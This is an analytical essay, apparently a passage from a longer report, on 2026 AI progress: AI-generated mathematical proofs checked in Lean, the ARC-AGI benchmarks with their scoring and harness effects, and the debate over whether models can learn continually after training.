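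Lean code accompanies 290 of the manuscripts, but even if the code runs without errors, someone must check that it states the same theorem as the paper. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, shows two lines of code that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In about 38 of the 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

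A computer could confirm the main claim of each of the remaining manuscripts, which number about 250, or 35% of the release. By mid-November nobody had systematically run the tests, although the post gives no reason to expect failures.

OpenAI's September solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, had a similar mismatch. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof differs from the one in the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

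The best-verified result since October comes from Anthropic. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he worked on with Claude, consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the organisation that develops Lean and the group behind its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They used several independent checkers, so an unnoticed bug in one of them is much less of a concern.

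### New ability or longer search

The Riemann proof is strong evidence that AI can contribute to new mathematics, but it doesn't show exactly what the model added. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced the technique with a chain of transformations and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out.

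In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that such a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes this remark and predicts that mathematicians will spend months studying how the proof works. Until they understand it, nobody can say whether Claude found a new idea or completed an enormous calculation based on Alpöge's idea.

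Other evidence is mixed. Quanta Magazine describes an AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques solved other important problems. In August OpenAI published ten results by Astra, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Human mathematicians also build on recent papers, so the borrowing weakens the claim of originality but doesn't refute it.

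Some abilities also existed before anyone noticed them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes a report that the older GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable later proved one of the August results in ordinary chat. Their developers may never have asked them to try. But knowing that a problem has a solution, and whether the answer is yes or no, helps a good deal.

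Search was part of Astra's success on the Erdős problems. Its two official solutions took 15 and 16 hours of working time, in which a model can try ideas, run programs and correct its proof. But the four other models had the same limits on money and time and solved nothing, so a larger search budget doesn't explain the difference. Astra was better either at choosing what to try or at turning an idea into a complete proof.

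None of this shows that RL made the difference. Repeating the test by Yue and colleagues would require giving the base model behind Astra or Claude thousands of attempts at the same problems, and outsiders don't have access to those base models. Better pretraining could account for much of the gain. For a forecast of AGI, the source of the gain matters less than whether the whole process keeps producing new abilities, as it has in mathematics.

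The need to check answers limits RL more seriously than the base model does. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls the standard method "fundamentally constrained to verifiable tasks", such as mathematics and competitive programming, and tries to train reasoning from expert demonstrations instead. If methods like that fail, models could keep proving famous theorems but improve much more slowly at work that is hard to check.

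## The ARC-AGI tests of learning on unfamiliar problems

Companies train their models on enormous numbers of mathematics problems, so the models' success in mathematics may owe a lot to practice. François Chollet argues that the real test of general intelligence is a problem unlike anything a system has practised. Since 2019 he has helped build three sets of such puzzles, called ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. People can solve them without preparation, but for years language models couldn't. By November 2026 the best models scored between 95% and 100% on all three, which raises the question of what passing a sceptic's test proves about AI.

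### Why Chollet separates skill from intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills and treats skill as its output. He weighs a system's skill against its starting knowledge, its practice, and how far the new tasks differ from the practised ones. If one player reaches a given level at chess after 100 games and another needs ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first learned far more efficiently. With unlimited practice, a developer can make a system highly skilled at almost any task, even if the system can't cope with anything new.

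Chollet's case against scaling follows from this. A base LLM, which has had only pretraining, answers by retrieving and blending patterns from its training text. A larger model trained on more text has more patterns, so it does better on any test that resembles the text. But no training set covers every situation, and scaling does little to help a model handle situations outside its training. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he thinks the enthusiasm for larger models blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents the remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in LLMs.

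The argument is weak where it assumes that learned patterns are always specific. A model might also learn general methods, such as guessing a rule and checking it against an example, which would help with problems it had never seen. The ARC tests are an attempt to find out whether models do learn such methods.

### Coloured grids and the surprise of o3

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the first grid of each pair might contain green outlines, and the second might contain the same outlines with every enclosed area filled in yellow. People take about 30 seconds per task on average. Each task has its own rule, so memorising other tasks shouldn't help much.

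In the first public competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much larger model built with the same approach, scored only 5% in 2024. This small gain was Chollet's best evidence that scaling pretraining did not produce the ability he meant.

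In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that all intuition about AI would need updating. He also disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, though not on the tasks used for scoring.

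The foundation that now runs the tests, ARC Prize, credits the jump to reasoning at answer time. According to its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), base LLMs still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Chollet's narrow claim about pretraining has therefore held up, and in a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he repeated that it had "plateaued on true generalization". But frontier companies no longer rely on pretraining alone, so the claim says little about the systems they sell. (Whether reasoning models count as a new paradigm is a separate dispute.)

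ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids but combined several rules in each task. People took about five minutes per task instead of 30 seconds. The best entry in that year's competition reached 24%. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 a task, and a harness built around Gemini 3 Pro at 54%, for $30 a task. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%.

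The foundation suspects that practice explains part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of grid puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. Few of the private tasks are then really unfamiliar to the model. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which translated the digits in a grid into the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge raised the score.

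### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with 135 small games. The player sees a board of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar objects, and tried to make every game different from the others and from existing video games. They published 25 easier games as a demonstration and kept 110 private.

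In a game labelled cd82, the board includes a container and a pattern in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another dips it in paint. The player must work out that the container's position determines which side gets painted, then use this to copy the pattern. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the rotation by its fourth move and the paint by its sixth, but never connected the two and scored zero. GPT-5.5 mistook the game for a falling-sand simulation.

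Such mistakes closely fit Chollet's argument. Both models kept interpreting new games as Tetris, Frogger, Pong or other games from their training data, and wasted moves on the wrong theory. Success could also mislead them. In another game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level in 37 moves using the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects of matching shape, and the model never recovered from the error.

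The scoring measures how quickly a player learns, in moves. If people need h moves for a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)²

Because the ratio of human moves to AI moves is squared, an AI that takes twice as many moves as people earns 25% on a level, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. This penalises systems that try many moves in the hope of finding a solution. The winner of a 2025 preview competition, which scored 12.58%, searched in this way, though it used a neural network to predict which moves would change the board. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, and finishing only the first three at human speed earns 40%. An AI can earn slightly more credit on a level by beating people, but its total for a game can't exceed 100%. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it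 has used five times the human number of moves, so the lowest score for a completed level in an official run is 4%, and the 1% case is hypothetical.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game. It says that humans solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten finished each one. An individual tester would often have scored much less. At launch, h was the number of moves used by the second-best of the ten, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later switched to roughly the median of those who completed the level, which is easier to beat. The choice of baseline hardly mattered while every model scored below 1%, but it matters for claims that AI has overtaken people.

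### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | Not stated |
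| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% | Not stated |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not stated |

The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. Its GPT-6 score of 99.95% matches the Provider Adapter run, so the November scores probably come from similar harnesses. They are not comparable with the 62.7% score. The safest measure of progress at OpenAI is the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months under the same harness.

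In the July essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto called a score of 7.8% both scandalously bad and scandalously good, and extrapolated that models would saturate the test by the end of the year. The forecast seemed bold, but progress was faster than Alberto predicted.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize's researchers thought that even an AI that could finish the games would need far more exploration than a person. Instead, they found an almost binary pattern, in which a frontier model that has understood a game generally plays it about as efficiently as people do.

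A model could get the 62.7% score by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than people, or by playing some levels well and failing to finish others. The binary pattern suggests that the second explanation is closer to the truth.

Astra kept unusually precise notes, recording objects, coordinates and rules in a shorthand it made up during the game. In a puzzle with adjustable mechanisms, for example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to plan three changes in order. In a separate trial where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs to handle combat, predict the guards' movements and check its predictions against the board.

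In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said he felt extraordinarily vindicated that an OpenAI product builds symbolic world models, which he had recommended for nearly a decade. Explicit symbols evidently helped, which supports his view. But Astra apparently developed its symbolic notation itself, so the result is poor evidence that progress has to wait for people to design the symbolic parts. Marcus also notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is, and suspects that it works best where answers are easy to verify.

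### What the harness contributes

The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from what each harness keeps between moves. The Standard harness keeps Astra's written replies, so Astra can write notes for later moves, but it discards the hidden reasoning. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses older parts of a long session instead of cutting them off. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

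| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The choice of harness mattered more than the effort setting. The adapter also saved money, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning doesn't have to work everything out again. When Astra solved a game under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

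OpenAI had pressed the point since July. Its post *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* objected that commercial developers fit their harnesses to each model, whereas ARC Prize used a deliberately generic one. ARC Prize answered that official scores need the same set-up for everyone, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. (Three times 7.8% is only 23%, less than the 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, so the claim in that headline must rest on different games or a different baseline.)

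ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it tried one that Duke University researchers had developed on three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without the harness. Much of the apparent intelligence had come from the people who wrote the harness. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, preserves a model's own reasoning and contains no strategies for the games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter uses documented features open to anyone who builds on OpenAI's models, though Live Science described it as proprietary and out of reach for rival developers.

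One could still object that the adapter does some of what the test should measure. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous competition, lists memory among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require, and the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness. But the adapter gives a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers didn't lose their train of thought after every move. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies. The widely reported jump from 7.8% to 99.9% mixes results from the two setups.

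### Practice, cost and simple worlds

It is harder to tell whether developers trained their models for this kind of game. The private games are designed to differ from the public ones, but a company could generate thousands of small games that come without instructions and train on those. In a Fast Company interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet called the treatment of ARC-AGI-2 "preemptive brute forcing" and predicted the same for ARC-AGI-3, though at greater difficulty and expense. According to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, he also told Fast Company that any rapid improvement on the new test would be real progress towards AGI.

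These two statements support different readings of the same result. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, its few moves in each new game understate the experience it drew on, which Chollet's definition requires counting. If OpenAI didn't, Astra comes close to what Chollet asked for. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't establish which is true. A company could help settle the question by disclosing how many such games its training included, but a new set of unfamiliar tasks in a completely different format would help more.

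Many other models still do very badly on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and 0.4%, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. High scores on the grid puzzles don't guarantee success in the games, as one would expect if developers had trained their models heavily on the older format. But GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern in July, with 92.5% and 7.8%, and OpenAI's next flagship did far better within two months. The low scores may therefore mean that other companies are months behind the leaders, rather than that only a few companies can do well in the games.

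Researchers also disagree about why models fail. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. A model receives the board as thousands of numbers and may not see that some of them form an object. ARC Prize concluded from the Duke experiment that perception was not holding frontier models back. The findings that Alberto quotes on GPT-5.6 Sol support that conclusion, since the model almost always grasped how a game worked but then failed to build a long enough plan. Both views could be right about different systems. The paper distinguishes programs that run for nine hours on a single graphics chip, as ARC Prize's public competition requires, from frontier models, which have no such limit.

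Astra is also expensive compared with people. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. The human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved, so Astra cost roughly 20 to 27 times as much. This would matter for the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which allows at most five times the cost of human labour. It matters less for Chollet's, which concerns the experience a system needs. The scoring doesn't count computation, so a model can think through any number of moves before making one. Extra spending alone doesn't explain the result, though, since Sol's run in July cost close to $20,000 and scored 7.8%.

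The most basic limit of the tests is that their games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. A manager who reorganises a department can't undo the decision and try again, and may never learn whether it was right. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly argues that Chollet's whole approach ties intelligence to one class of abstract puzzle, and so risks measuring aptitude for those puzzles. This objection applies just as much now that models pass the tests as it did when they were failing.

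### What a pass proves

A reader's comment on Alberto's essay compares the ARC tests to Karl Popper's account of science, in which an experiment can refute a theory but never prove it. A system that can't learn a game ordinary people pick up in ten minutes isn't a general intelligence of the human kind, but one that can may still fail at other tasks. ARC Prize took the same position before any model came close to passing, so its caution about Astra is more credible than if it had raised the standard afterward.

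The foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. The foundation's analysis, which Chollet reviewed before publication, gives no date for AGI. TechRadar reprinted Chollet's remark about a delay of five to ten years in October 2026, but he made it before o3, so it doesn't indicate his present view.

But a pass can still refute some predictions. In March 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* said that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach", and described reasoning models as tied to the domains they had trained on. Six months later, a model from the same line of development learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most of the people who had finished them. This showed that such models don't need human-written strategies for each new environment, at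 least when the environments are simple. The prediction about innovation remains untested, because the games don't require any.

According to *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026), Knoop considers invention the main remaining gap and says that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on it. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes the theme of ARC-AGI-4 as open-ended innovation. ARC Prize is also looking for ways to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. The present games also don't test learning that lasts beyond a single session.

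Such a test will be harder to interpret than the first three. Untrained people could pass those, so a model's failure showed that it lacked an ability nearly everyone has. Most people never invent a new scientific concept. If ARC-AGI-4 requires inventions of that kind, a model could fail it and still match the average person, which would make it AGI under some definitions.

Results on the earlier tests also weaken any forecast based on a low first score. Models took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1, with o3, about 15 months to come close to 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months to do well on ARC-AGI-3, with Astra. Targeted practice may have shortened the last two periods. But if models start near zero on ARC-AGI-4, that alone will be weak evidence that AGI is more than five years away.

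## Learning after training

GPT-6 Astra can work out an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, but its parameters, or weights, don't change as it plays, so it keeps nothing from the experience after the session ends. Companies train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes. An employee, by contrast, keeps getting better at a job for months or years. This lasting improvement is called continual learning, and some sceptics think AI can't replace skilled workers without it, however well it does on tests.

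The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) came to this view after spending over a hundred hours trying to use LLMs in his business. He asked them to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that they never improved. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became useful after he rewrote about four paragraphs, but it forgot what it had learned about his style when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions.

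Patel thinks that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that AI would be able to do a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed in a reply to the essay that learning on the job is very useful, but he doubted that its absence was the main obstacle. He wrote that fine-tuning with a little RL would probably have solved Patel's podcast tasks, though no company offered this as an easy feature. In software, models in mid-2025 mostly failed because they were confused or bad at acting independently. Greenblatt considers the gap between models and people a matter of degree, with models worse at judging their own work and learning less from each example.

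### Why companies freeze the weights

An obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it is in use. The main technical problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

A tiny model is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it predicts a number as

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights start at zero. In task A, the inputs 1 and 1 should give 2, and training moves both weights to 1. In task B, the inputs 1 and 0 should give 3. Training on B raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because the second input is zero. The model now gets B right but answers 4 on task A. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but the data for B contain no reason to change w₂.

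Training on both tasks together can find weights that work for both. Developers can therefore limit forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, though this takes more computation. They can also keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, but a small adapter can store only a limited amount of information.

Companies also have practical reasons to freeze weights. One set of weights can serve millions of customers, but a model that learned from each of them might reveal one customer's secrets to another unless each had a separate copy or adapter. A model that keeps changing after its safety tests may also stop behaving as it did in them.

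### Six months with a firm's accounts

Suppose an AI assistant joins a firm's finance department in January and reads 20,000 tokens of invoices, messages and corrections every working day. After six months, or 125 working days, it has read 2.5 million tokens. By then, a good human bookkeeper would know which supplier bills in euros, why the auditors asked in February for an unusual treatment of leases, and which odd entries to make a phone call about.

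The assistant could retain some of this in several ways. The context window is the text a model can take in at once, and the table assumes it holds a million tokens.

| Method | What the assistant has in June | What it probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Every word of the last 50 working days | The February discussion, and everything else if the session restarts |
| Saved notes | Facts and rules that it wrote down | Reasons and details that seemed unimportant at the time |
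| Retrieval, which searches an archive | Any document it thinks to look for | Documents it doesn't know it needs, and patterns spread across hundreds of them |
| Periodic retraining by the developer | Habits common to many firms | Recent events, and facts that appeared only once or twice |
| Weight updates in use | Possibly a feel for which entries look wrong | Whatever the updates have overwritten |

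Notes are the cheapest of these and already quite useful, but they often leave out the reason for a decision. Patel complains that the coding assistant Claude Code would undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. The finance assistant could easily do the same in June and wrongly change the treatment of leases.

Models can also rely on notes too much. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5 tends to treat notes at the start of its context as important even when they are irrelevant to the task, whereas Claude ignores an irrelevant one. It also predicts that models will use notes better as they improve, and that saved memories will be a fairly good substitute for continual learning over 2026 and 2027.

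*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that most research now takes the same approach, treating continual learning as context management, which means choosing what text to give a frozen model. This would probably cover most of the work on the firm's accounts, since bookkeeping depends heavily on facts and rules that people can write down. It would work less well for Patel's video editor, whose skill consists of many small judgements about what an audience likes.

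### Byrnes's argument about imitation

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, makes a stronger claim. He argues that no amount of training on human behaviour will produce a model that learns as people do. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Real continual learning means building new concepts on top of other new concepts, as a student of mathematics does over months.
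2. People do this by changing the connections in their brains. A frozen LLM would have to do it with its activations, the temporary numbers that it computes from the text in its context.
3. To imitate a long period of learning, those activations would have to simulate millions of weight changes, each of which depends on the ones before.
4. No practical LLM can do that, so imitating people who learn doesn't give a model their ability to learn.

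Byrnes illustrates this with the Atari game Breakout. Suppose one program learns the game by trial and error over a million moves, and an LLM-like network is trained to imitate it at every stage. If both then play another ten million moves, the first program will keep finding better strategies. Byrnes predicts that the imitator won't improve much beyond the play it was trained to imitate.

The first step sets a high standard for what counts as learning, and much paid work doesn't require learning of that kind. Byrnes himself thinks that a person who had read as much code as an LLM could do METR's eight-hour software tasks by recombining familiar ideas, without learning anything new. The same is largely true of doing the firm's accounts, which involves new facts but only ordinary bookkeeping concepts.

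The second is accurate for a frozen model, but companies can update the weights. Byrnes excludes methods that do this from his argument. He expects someone to eventually invent real continual learning through an explicit learning algorithm rather than imitation, but he doubts that anyone can adapt LLMs to do it.

Most of the dispute is about the last two steps. An LLM passes each token through a fixed series of layers, and information can't flow from a later layer back to an earlier one while it processes that token. This limits how many steps of thought can build on one another in a single pass. Byrnes imagines an LLM trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and it would have to work all this out again for every token. He predicts that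 it couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the textbooks, however long it reasoned.

Critics of the post reply that a reasoning model can write down what it has understood and read it back in at the first layer, which removes the fixed limit on dependent steps. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can do a million steps in sequence. But the results must pass through the written tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000, each token carries at most about 17 bits. Byrnes answers that the model's notes are only a longer textbook, which a network without the concepts still can't understand. A person's notes help her because her brain has changed in the meantime.

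According to Byrnes, nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. The comments on his post offer only thin evidence. One commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate 50 rounds of an algorithm that chooses among slot machines, and the network kept learning up to round 100. But that problem requires little more than a running tally for each machine. Another commenter cited a paper in which an imitator seemed to surpass its teacher, then conceded that he had misread the graph.

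Reasoning models show that writing out intermediate steps works very well for problems built from familiar concepts. This makes it hard to dismiss note-taking without further argument, but it doesn't settle whether notes help when a problem requires concepts the model lacks.

Byrnes's argument is a good reason to doubt that imitation alone will produce a continual learner, but it applies only partly to frontier models, because companies also train them with RL. Byrnes acknowledged that his post had blurred the distinction between imitation and RL. As RL tasks get longer, they increasingly reward a model for learning something early in a task and using it later. The argument also includes no estimate of how long the alternative to imitation alone will take.

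### A score of zero for memory

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure how far models fall short, they adapt tests of human intelligence to ten abilities worth ten points each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models got zero for storing long-term memories.

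The memory tasks are easy for people. They include recalling an address from earlier in the day, summarising the end of a novel draft from yesterday, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed that week. An assistant with saved notes could do at least some of them. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard long context windows and retrieval as "capability contortions", which use one ability to hide the lack of another. They consider long contexts expensive and expect them to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

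This is a reasonable way to study a model's mind, but it is less useful for forecasting the model's effect on jobs. An employer wouldn't care whether an assistant stored the balance-sheet format in its weights or in a file, as long as it used the right one.

Other critics object to the equal weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, notes that a system with 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage still earns nine points from the two combined. He doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They warn that a system with no long-term memory could score 90% overall and still be severely limited, and they recommend reporting all ten scores.

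*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a stricter way to combine the ten scores. An ordinary average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which is why GPT-5 gets 16% on the geometric mean instead of zero. His measure averages over a range of such means, from lenient to very strict, and gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Raising GPT-5's memory score from 0 to 30% would add only three points to the ordinary average but would raise his measure substantially.

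As support, Fourati notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's best result on ARC-AGI-2, about 18%. The similarity now looks like a coincidence, since later models scored nearly 90% on ARC-AGI-2, which doesn't require remembering anything from one puzzle to the next.

No 2026 model seems to have an official score. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would do better, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% on every ability. He listed learning from experience, beyond about a week's worth of context, among the things AI still did worse than almost anyone. GPT-5's score of 57% is therefore useful as a record of its weaknesses in 2025, but it is a poor guide to how far the best systems now are from AGI.

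### How much experience a model needs

Even a model that could safely update its weights might learn too slowly to be useful. People are far more sample-efficient than models, meaning they learn more from each example. The BabyLM challenge, a contest to train language models on a childlike amount of text, allows 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. DeepSeek's largest 2026 model trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 25 trillion words, which is 250,000 times as many. The best methods of Kim and colleagues raised sample efficiency about fivefold, which would still leave a 50,000-fold gap.

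The usual reply is that evolution has already done some of a child's learning. A network's weights start out random, so pretraining has to supply what a child gets from both evolution and experience. It would be fairer to compare how an adult and a pretrained model learn something new. A pretrained model can often learn a new format or simple rule from a handful of examples in its context.

But evolution can't have passed on much specific knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters and holds at most 750 megabytes, while DeepSeek's training text comes to about 130 terabytes. Evolution more likely supplied a brain that learns efficiently. That helps to explain the gap, but engineers would still have to find a comparably good way of learning. (Children also learn from what they see and touch, which a count of words leaves out.)

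Developers can partly compensate with scale. Greenblatt points out that a company needs to train a model only once and can then run many copies. A model trained on the accounts of 10,000 firms would have more experience than any human bookkeeper, even if it learned little from each. This works for skills that many firms share, but not for the habits of one firm, whose staff might correct the assistant only 60 times in six months. If the model needs thousands of examples to change its behaviour, the firm can't supply enough.

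If someone found a method as efficient as human learning, progress could be very fast. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime. The largest known training run of 2025 used roughly 1,700 times as many. But he expects that AI will use far more computation and data to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners.

### Methods that change the weights

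Several recent methods are designed to let a model learn during use. One of them, test-time training, briefly trains the model on a problem before the model answers it. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way on variations of each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle's examples, and it solved 53% of the public validation puzzles. But they used a separate adapter for each puzzle, so nothing the model learned from one puzzle carried over to the next.

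*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), also from MIT, comes closer to continual learning. A 7-billion-parameter model reads a passage, writes its own study material about it and trains on that material. RL rewards material that leads to better answers later. With this method, the model answered 47% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But it still showed catastrophic forgetting, getting worse at questions about earlier passages as it trained on new ones.

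*Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, tries to keep a network from forgetting old knowledge when it learns something new. The parts of the network that update quickly adapt to recent text, while those that update slowly preserve older knowledge. The researchers' language models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, did somewhat better on standard tests than ordinary models of the same size.

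Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA (2026) gives a model the contents of a document without a training run. A second network reads the document and produces an adapter for the model. One of Byrnes's critics offered this as evidence that LLMs are catching up, but Byrnes replied that it isn't what he means by real continual learning.

These results come from small models and short tests, so they don't show that any of the methods would work at frontier scale. None of the tests resembles working in one job for six months. Saved notes and retrieval do work with frontier models, but they don't change the models' weights.

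### What it implies about dates

People who expect short timelines mostly agree that continual learning matters, but they expect it to arrive soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, shares Patel's concern. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said there was some evidence that the problem "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would arrive in 2026. None of the methods described above clearly supports Douglas's prediction, although companies may be keeping better ones secret.

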